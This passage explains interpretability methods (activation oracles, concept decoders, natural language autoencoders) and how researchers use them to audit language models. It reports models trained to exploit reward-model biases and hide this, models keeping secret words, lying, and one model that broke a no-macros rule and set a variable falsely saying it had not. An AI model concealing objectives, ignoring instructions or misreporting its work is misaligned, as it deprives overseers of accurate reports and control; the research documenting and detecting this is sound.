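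Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on ordinary web text. They cut each passage into three 16-token pieces, gave the encoder the activations from the middle piece, and had the decoder predict the last piece. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped being used as training went on, until the researchers added a penalty that pulls unused concepts towards current activations.

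They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as marital status. The dataset includes a conversation only if the model's answers to several questions are consistent with the assumption, so the labels depend on how the model behaves as well as on what it was told. This partly solves the labelling problem in Pan and colleagues' method.

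The decoder was tested on gender and age, two user attributes left out of its training. When trained on at least 36 million tokens of web text, it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that received the whole activation, so the constraint reduced performance little on this task.

The limit of 16 concepts per token hurt performance more in a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. Huang and colleagues asked each decoder what the assistant was thinking about and counted how often it identified the harmful action. When the request was disguised as part of a dream, the concept decoder identified the action in 50% of cases, while every other method stayed below 30%. For a more complicated trick, removing the limit at test time more than tripled the concept decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had evidently left out important information.

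Once the constraint is removed, the concept decoder has the same architecture as the LatentQA decoder. Both were trained on the same data, but the concept decoder did substantially better on the jailbreaks. Training a decoder to work from a few concepts seems to improve its answers even when the full activation is available, perhaps because it has to learn finer distinctions.

### Checking an answer against the concepts

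The constraint is mainly useful for checking surprising answers. Llama usually says it refuses harmful requests to keep the user safe. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had an automatically generated description that included legal contexts and responsibility.

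This is weak support, because the question offers self-interest as one of two possible answers, and the concept's description also lists full stops, so the concept might be active in much ordinary text. Even if legal ideas were present, that would not show that they caused the refusal.

The evidence is stronger in a second case, where Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the decoder was asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in more than 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so an intervention supports the decoder's description. In the refusal case, the only support is that two readings of the same activation agree.

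The check also depends on the descriptions of the concepts, which come from a separate automatic process. For one user whom the model took to be male, the relevant concepts were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". This list makes sense to someone who already knows the answer, but would be hard to interpret otherwise.

### A simpler preparation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested how much it helps to train an oracle to turn activations into text before training it to answer questions. They first trained some copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as natural language autoencoders, which learn without labels to describe activations. They trained other copies only to reproduce between 1 and 50 tokens of the text before an activation. They then fine-tuned all the copies on Pan and colleagues' questions.

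Every copy prepared as an autoencoder did better than a model with no preparation. But copies trained to reproduce preceding tokens were often just as good, and they were simpler to train and needed less compute. More autoencoder training did not steadily improve the oracle. For someone who only wants a question-answering oracle, reproducing preceding tokens is probably the better task to start with.

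Too much of this initial training can do harm, though. In one test, oracles that had first trained on two or three million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question, even after fine-tuning on questions.

### Wording, invention and vagueness

In the same experiments, simple changes to the wording of a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. One test asked why a model had deliberately underperformed, either with an open question ("Why did the assistant answer with this?") or with one that suggested a reason ("Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"). A difference of a few points between two oracles can therefore come from the wording. Huang and colleagues had the same problem both with decoders and when they questioned the model directly. In the jailbreak test they tried three wordings and kept the best one for each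 method and jailbreak, which inflates the absolute rates for every method.

When a question has two possible answers, the experimenter can correct for the effect of their order. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then asked again with the two words swapped, and averaged the results. Suppose the oracle's score for "evaluation" minus its score for "deployment" is 3 in one order and −1 in the other. The average is 1, so the oracle leans towards "evaluation" once order is accounted for, and the order shifts the score by 2 in either direction. Averaging removes the effect of order but not the effect of suggesting the two answers.

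Oracles also give confident answers that are made up. When one of Anthropic's oracles was asked about a response to a request for ways to bypass electronic locks, it said that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such fabrications harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. They add that training the oracles only minimally, on a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

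Yet the released Qwen3 oracles, trained on the broader mixture, have similar faults. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles often answered too vaguely to be proved wrong, and gave confident but false answers when pressed for detail. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers in an earlier safety test were too generic to check. An answer normally gives no sign of how certain the oracle is, and asking the oracle to state its confidence may not help. Earlier work on ordinary language models found that stated confidence barely predicts whether an answer is correct, and the calibration study found the same problem in oracles.

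An oracle can also fail to name a concept that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, and the accompanying post reports that each blind spot corresponds to the concept in the oracle's own training. Disabling the oracle's middle-to-late layers restored its ability to name the concept, so the information had reached the oracle, but later processing had failed to turn it into the right word. Because the failing oracle was usually confident, even a confident negative answer is poor evidence that a concept is absent.

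Better training helps somewhat. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) found that performance rises steeply with the number of activations supplied, though more activations also make it easier to reconstruct the text. A post on the same work recommends injecting vectors at twice the matched length, though less firmly than its other changes. Together, the changes made the oracles much less vague, but only slightly more capable and slightly less likely to make things up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which criticizes the Qwen3 oracles, also attributes the problems to the training rather than the basic approach. It suggests training oracles on models' reasoning and rewarding them for admitting uncertainty.

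### Averaged and difference vectors

Most of the training and testing used activations from single runs, but two experiments show that trained verbalisers can also extract some information from differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned each of two base models separately to give harmful advice on finance, extreme sports or medicine, producing six models. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on a harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first ten tokens. They then asked the oracle, which had never been trained on such differences, to describe "what is happening in this text".

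An agent based on GPT-5 received ten of the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, meaning the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. An existing method designed for these differences scored about the same, but the experimenters had to tune its steering strength over roughly 100 trials. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic, so it is unclear whether any method could have scored higher.

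Huang and colleagues used the 58 concepts from Lindsey's injection experiments. For each concept, they subtracted the activations for an unrelated paragraph from those for a paragraph about the concept, then added the difference to Llama's activations for the message "Hi." The concept decoder output a directly relevant concept much more often than either the LatentQA decoder or Llama itself, although the concept decoder had never been trained on steered activations. Interpreting this sum is easier than interpreting the difference alone, because the sum still contains the offset common to ordinary activations.

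Activation oracles rescale the vectors they receive to the same length, which affects how they read differences. In the earlier example with an offset, subtracting the general mean raised the average's cosine with the concept part from 0.24 to 0.95, so after rescaling, the oracle receives the concept about four times as strongly from the centred average as from the original. The oracle also rescales noise, so a difference between two nearly identical activations enters at full strength, and its length no longer indicates that there was almost nothing to describe.

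In both experiments, each difference came from one prompt or one pair of paragraphs, so the results don't show how well a verbaliser describes an average over many prompts or languages. Centring an average makes its concept clearer but removes the offset, which should make it look less like the oracle's training data. The newer recipe that fills every layer of the oracle would suit layer-by-layer averages like those of Dumas and colleagues, but not a steering vector from a single layer.

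## Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a verbaliser without labelled answers by judging each description on whether another model could rebuild the activation from it. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and learns to recover the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits of new Claude models, partly to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested.

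### The round trip

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a short introduction to the method, describes three copies of one language model. A frozen copy supplies the activations, another becomes the verbaliser, and another becomes the reconstructor. They work together as follows:

1. The frozen model processes a text, and the experimenter records the residual stream at one token, usually about two thirds of the way through the layers.
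2. The experimenter scales this activation to a fixed length and puts it into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one special token. The rest of the prompt asks for an explanation of the vector.
3. The verbaliser writes four or five snippets of text.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, receives this text inside a fixed prompt.
5. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

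*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains why the last step is necessary. The reconstructor's activation comes from processing a description, while the original activation came from processing other text. The two lie in different regions of the space, and the map takes the first region to the second.

The fixed length in step 2 is much larger than the length of a normal input vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. If so, the extra length partly solves a problem with untrained verbalisers, the mismatch between layers.

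In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already proposed a similar design, called a consistency lens, that checks a description by reconstructing the vector from it. Slava Chalnev independently developed cycle-consistent activation oracles at about the same time as the NLA work. Cycle consistency is the idea that translating a sentence into another language and back should return the original sentence. Chalnev's method also pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor, fine-tunes both, and then improves the descriptions by reinforcement learning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the approach to much larger models and tested it as an auditing tool.

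### Measuring the reconstruction

Training tries to minimise the squared distance between each activation h and its reconstruction, averaged over many activations and descriptions:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is a description that the verbaliser writes for h, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. All activations have length 1 after rescaling. To judge whether an error is large, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄. This gives the fraction of variance explained:

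FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.5 and the average reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0.

If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is its cosine with the original. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues write the training reward in this form in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). An error of 0.15 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.93. This high cosine partly reflects an offset that all activations share, which gives them an average cosine of 0.71 with their mean in this example. FVE gives no credit for reproducing that offset.

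Published FVE figures are not always comparable, because they depend on the baseline. The mean of many vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 (0.71 in the example). Rescaling the mean to length 1 before using it as the guess raises the baseline error from 0.5 to 0.59, so the same reconstructions have an FVE of 0.74. According to the model page *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a different baseline, apparently of this kind, would raise the model's reported FVE by about 10 percentage points.

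### Regression and reinforcement learning

The reconstructor and the verbaliser need different kinds of training because the verbaliser's output reaches the reconstructor as text. The reconstructor is trained by regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. Each training step computes the gradient of the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error.

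The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it writes. A tiny change in its weights makes some words slightly more likely, but it does not gradually turn one word into another, so the gradient cannot pass back through the text. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as the reward. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and each is compared with the group's average. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, the average error is 0.15, so the update makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely.

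Both parts learn from the same batch of descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the logarithm of the error in the reward, originally to limit the influence of a few very long activations. They now scale every activation to length 1, so the logarithm is no longer needed for this. In informal tests, removing it slowed training but improved the writing at the same FVE.

### Starting from summaries

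An unmodified copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as an input token, so at first it writes nonsense when given one. To avoid unstable training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned the verbaliser and the reconstructor before reinforcement learning. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

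For example, one text about a Korean royal court breaks off mid-title, after "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal historical style and the sequence of political events, and ends with the need to complete "Joseon Dynasty".

Claude sees only the text, never the activation, so the verbaliser first learns what an outside reader would say about a passage. The instructions ask Claude to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. They used mostly ordinary documents rather than chats for this stage, because a chat would encourage Claude to guess at an assistant's thoughts.

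Reinforcement learning could quickly ruin the readable style of these summaries, since the loss favours any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation. The verbaliser's objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

reward − β D_KL(V ‖ V₀)

V₀ is the verbaliser just after fine-tuning, V is the current verbaliser, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far V's next-token probabilities have moved from V₀'s. If training raises the probability of a token from 1% to 50%, that token adds 0.5 × ln 50 ≈ 1.96 to the divergence. A rise from 25% to 50% adds only 0.35. Strange wording therefore has to improve the reconstruction considerably to outweigh the penalty.

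The penalty keeps the text fluent but does not make it true, and the quality of the writing still declined steadily during training. The initial fine-tuning also matters, because in early runs without it some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

### Results and cost

Fine-tuning on summaries typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount.

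Other researchers have since trained their own NLAs. The table compares the original Gemma 3 27B NLA with two later ones, from ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* and Vitenko's *VERS* (2026).

| Model | FVE after fine-tuning | FVE after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.53 | about 0.78 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The differences may come from the training data or the baseline as much as from the models. FVE also depends heavily on the type of text. Vitenko's NLA reached 0.63 on new web pages and chats, but only 0.30 on a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. An FVE measured on ordinary documents can therefore be a poor guide to how well an NLA will work on the text an auditor cares about.

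For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. The activation oracle for Qwen3 8B, a model less than a third of the size, took ten. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token beyond roughly this length, so an auditor has to choose which parts of a long transcript to describe.

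Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained smaller NLAs for Qwen3 8B, with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. Each run had 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Each round used eight descriptions of each of 256 activations, so a run used about a million descriptions.

### Five tests with known answers

A higher FVE means that the text gives the reconstructor more information, but a person may not learn more from reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used five tasks in which the set-up determines the right answer, and had a grader try to find that answer from the descriptions alone. In one task, a model sees about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square always marks the correct option or always marks an incorrect one, and the description should reveal which. Other tasks concern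 traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, and a model's reasons for deliberately underperforming.

Performance improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some of the gains were modest. Fine-tuning on summaries had already brought the NLA for Opus 4.6 to 83% accuracy on a classification task, and reinforcement learning raised this to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may not contain the missing information, that the information may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

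The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but the result suggests that FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs for different models.

A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores therefore show whether an NLA is improving, but not whether it reveals anything that the text does not. To test this, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B for a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language, and the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself.

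The information must have come from the activations, because the verbaliser receives nothing else about the text. But the verbaliser may have drawn the conclusion itself, perhaps helped by its initial training on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the descriptions for these questions.

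Longer training can make descriptions better in some ways and worse in others. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, all the scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions became better at naming secret words and injected concepts but worse at identifying historical periods and mentioning plausible techniques for mathematics problems, even as the reconstruction kept improving. A description has limited space, and training may replace details useful to an auditor with others more useful for reconstruction.

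### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor accepts any text, including a description that a person has edited. If z is the original description and z′ the edited one, the difference between the two reconstructions is a steering vector:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

The experimenter adds it to the activation after scaling it to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

h̃ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

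Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, then added the resulting vector at the line break only.

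The steering worked about half the time. With α at 0.5 or above, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common rhymes became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. Fewer than 80% of the lines ended with either word, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activation with the full reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Replacement discards everything that the reconstruction fails to capture, while adding the difference between the two reconstructions keeps the original activation and cancels the errors they share. But replacement did work in Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning, so the layer probably matters too.

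Because the edited description contains the word "mouse", the vector might simply make that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that does not mention the desired answer. A system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The NLA's descriptions of the activation at the token that closes the line of code stated that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the five differences, and added the average at the same token. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. The vectors increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

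Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture a belief about the reward, and that this belief affects the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may respond to the vector as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. In that case, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it represents a belief.

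Another, simpler explanation is that the vector only weakened the information about the reward. This could have the same effect, because Opus always gave an odd number when the prompt had no reward code. Deleting the mention of a reward, instead of reversing it, would test this. Small details of the prompt also determine whether Opus chooses odd or even numbers, and the experiment does not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

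### Edited descriptions and averaged examples

Editing a description largely avoids the unwanted differences that can enter a difference in means, because the two texts are identical apart from the edit. In this respect the method resembles early steering vectors, which came from a single pair of prompts, but it uses a pair of descriptions. However, the vector depends on what the reconstructor associates with the edited words, and the target model may associate them with something else.

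Averaging over descriptions also removes less than averaging over examples. The five descriptions in the reward experiment all describe one activation, so averaging reduces only the random variation in their wording, to about 45% of its original size if the variations are independent. Anything specific to that prompt stays in the vector unreduced. This is acceptable for changing one answer, but a vector for general use has to work in many situations.

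Vitenko built a similar vector to make Qwen3 1.7B check its own reasoning less often. The NLA described the model's activation at 35 points in the solution to one competition problem, each just before a paragraph that begins with a word of doubt such as "Wait". The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed one predicting that the solution continues. The NLA reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and Vitenko scaled the difference between each pair to length 1 and averaged the results. Vitenko then added this vector at the model's paragraph breaks while it solved new problems.

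On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, this reduced token use by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500 test, it reduced token use by 31.3% and accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3–7 points at every model size Vitenko tried. The vector suppresses necessary checks along with needless ones. Even in the solution the vector came from, one of the doubts was justified, because the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem stated 288.

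The edited vector needed few examples, while Vitenko also built a difference in means from 297 correct solutions, taking from each one activation before a "Wait" paragraph and one before an ordinary paragraph. Edited vectors from additional points or solutions had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another, and none worked clearly better. However, training the NLA itself took about 900,000 activations, so the method saves data only if researchers use the same NLA for many vectors.

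How much the descriptions contributed is uncertain, because Vitenko did not test vectors from hand-written texts with no activation behind them. If two such texts about doubting and continuing gave an equally good vector, the reconstructor would be enough without the verbaliser. The wording of an edit can also be a poor guide to its effect. Subtracting Vitenko's vector made the model express doubt more often, but a vector from an edit that predicted doubt did not.

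### Describing sums and averages

Although NLAs normally train on single activations, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions also follow vector arithmetic. They used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and counted how often the description of the result included "queen".

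They tried about 30,000 such combinations on each of four open models. When the activations came from the words' own tokens, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The verbaliser might have inferred the answer from one word, such as "queen" from "woman", but the combined vector still produced the answer 77–82% of the time among analogies where descriptions of that word's activation alone never did.

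This test is easier than describing a difference in means, because a difference in means lacks the offset that activations share. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of that offset, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. But for most of the word-game models that Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested, the NLAs could still find the secret word in the difference between the fine-tuned model and its original.

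Bazzani and Mossing studied averages over neighbouring tokens, mainly to reduce the number of descriptions needed. With one description per 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs about 157 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging loses less information when the information is spread across many tokens. Averaging over 16 tokens cuts independent noise to a quarter, so a feature present at every token becomes four times stronger relative to the noise. But if a feature is present at only one token, averaging shrinks it to a sixteenth, making it four times weaker relative to the noise.

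The word-game models revealed their secret word mainly at the start of the assistant's turn, and the NLA found it less often as the averaging window grew. When a model invented a fact, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window became wider than the passage.

Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to handle such input by making a quarter of its training examples averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. It was better than an NLA trained only on single tokens at finding secret words and injected concepts in averages over many tokens, and did about as well on most single-token tests. The new NLA also takes activations from 28 layers at once, which would suit layer-by-layer averages. But each average in its training data came from neighbouring tokens in one text, so it might need further training to describe an average over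 several languages.

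## Audits of models with planted and natural faults

An auditor looks for faults that a model's answers do not reveal. To test an auditing tool, researchers can plant a fault in a model and see whether an auditor using the tool finds it. Faults that arise by accident are a harder test because nobody knows the cause in advance, so every explanation needs a separate check.

### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The first stage of training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that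 it was doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier research on this model. It could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. The agent succeeded if its final report established that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing a bias, such as chocolate in every recipe, was not enough.

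Anthropic reports that the agent won 12–15% of the time with an NLA but no training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found the chocolate described as an instance of known reward-model biases.

The NLA also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. It made no difference when the agent could search only the first-stage data, because a search for "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented study. Agents with only the first-stage data did better than agents with all the data, because the latter expected the cause to lie in the later stage and searched mostly there.

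Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. They also added explicit credit for evidence from inside the model, which an older grader had undervalued. This probably helped the agents with an NLA, though agents with a sparse autoencoder could have earned the same credit.

The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. In earlier work, autoencoders helped agents win only if the autoencoders' training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both tools on generic text.

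The comparison is still uneven, because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the invented documents. The verbaliser may have detected a weak sign of reward-model bias in an activation and added details learned from those documents. This matters little for finding the fault, since the audited model learned the same details, but a description can contain information that was not in the activation.

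The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of a new model has no such research for choosing the layer, and the usual choice is two thirds of the way through.

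Even with an NLA, most audits failed. If the runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, 20 runs have a 94% chance of at least one success. The auditor would then have to recognise the right explanation among about 17 wrong ones. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and did not significantly increase the number it found.

### Secret words

With the word-game models, auditors have a more precise answer to find, which is the secret word that each model hints at but never states. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of these models, made by fine-tuning four base models once for each secret word ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). They described the activation at every token with NLAs trained only on the base models. The secret word appeared in 14–27% of the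 descriptions.

Only 3 of the 384 transcripts contained the word, so the verbaliser could rarely have copied it from the text. To rule out guessing, Torrielli and colleagues compared models with different secrets on identical text. The table gives the percentage of token positions where the description contained each word.

| Base model | Own word, all text | Own word, identical text | Another model's word, identical text |
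|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.8 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

If the verbaliser had only reconstructed or interpreted the text, it would have named the same words for all three models. The fact that it did not is some of the clearest evidence that an NLA can report information that is in the activations but not in the text.

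Describing every token takes a lot of computation, so Torrielli and colleagues also looked for a way to choose tokens in advance. A simple classifier that used only a token's place in the conversation usually did better than measurements of the model's uncertainty, attention or activations. They counted a transcript as a success if it had at least one relevant description. Describing only the 5% of tokens the classifier chose, about four in a typical word-game transcript, gave 95.8% of the success rate from describing every token, compared with 59.4% for random tokens. The classifier learned from descriptions already marked as relevant or irrelevant, which an auditor looking for a new kind of fault would not have.

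Lies were much harder to find than secret words. In a collection of honest and dishonest conversations, only 1.0% of descriptions for Gemma 3 27B and 2.3% for Llama 3.3 70B mentioned deception. Within the replies, such descriptions were eight to nine times as common when the model was lying. But for Llama, about two thirds of the mentions of deception came from system messages, most of which told the model to lie. Many of these descriptions may therefore reflect the instruction rather than anything the model concealed.

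### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and its original can describe the difference between their activations on the same prompt x at the same token p:

d_p(x) = h_p(x; fine-tuned) − h_p(x; original)

Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this for 20 secret words in each of the same four base models. Their prompts, such as a request for a bedtime story about a shy robot, had nothing to do with the game, but the NLAs still named the secret word for most of the models.

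Subtraction helps because the prompt affects both models in nearly the same way, so most of its effect cancels and mainly the change from fine-tuning remains. On neutral prompts this change is small. The squared distance between the two models' activations was typically 9–18% of the variance of the original model's activations across prompts. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 fails to reproduce 30% of the variance, so its description of the whole activation could leave out the entire effect of fine-tuning.

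Prompts that asked for the secret word produced a larger change, typically 26–72% of the same variance. This helps explain why Torrielli and colleagues, who used such prompts, could find the words without subtracting anything.

The best places to look for the secret word were the system prompt and the template tokens around it, which come before the user's message. Activations there do not depend on what the user asks, so an auditor needs no special prompt and the model does not have to write anything. But each of these positions tended to reveal a given model's word almost always or almost never, so it is safer to check several. Within the user's message, the word appeared less often but for more of the models. The assistant's turn was the least informative, although Bazzani and Mossing found secret words mainly at its start when they described ordinary activations of Qwen3 8B.

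Some apparent successes turned out to be false when the descriptions were compared across models. The NLAs produced "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every model, whatever its secret. An auditor who doesn't know the secret should therefore check whether a recurring word also appears in the descriptions for other fine-tuned models before trusting it.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained the NLAs further on such differences, with a bonus for naming the right word. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven words left out of training. Mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%, so the NLA had not simply learned to name more objects. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

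Broader changes were harder to identify. An agent used the descriptions to try to work out what training had changed in three Qwen models fine-tuned on harmful advice, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method designed for activation differences. An agent that could only ask the models up to five questions scored 1.80. The NLA's descriptions usually began with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article with financial advice, and the agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding.

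Reusing an NLA on a fine-tuned model works only if the fine-tuning was light. After further training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, the Qwen model had changed so much that the original NLA was useless. Even the light fine-tuning for the word game lowered the FVE for Llama 3.3 70B by 0.24–0.39 on prompts about the secret word. An auditor can measure how much the activations have changed before deciding whether to reuse an NLA.

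### Faults that nobody planted

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on one prompt that the model had answered in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

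The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. The descriptions referred to the language of the answer long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. They suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not, and later found such examples in the training data.

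This discovery confirms a specific prediction, though only training a model without those examples could show that they caused the fault. The case also shows an advantage of descriptions that are produced without a question. An auditor would have had little reason to ask an activation oracle about the user's native language, and a question about Russian would have suggested the answer.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result.

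The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. Its answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

The graph supports the account of where the answer came from, but not the references to deception in some descriptions. Those references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had detected the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but it relies on the absence of earlier references, and an NLA can miss things.

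Motives are even harder to check. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, used one anyway, and set a variable stating that it had not. The code proves the statement false. The evidence that the model meant to mislead a grader comes from the NLA's descriptions, since the model wrote nothing about a grader.

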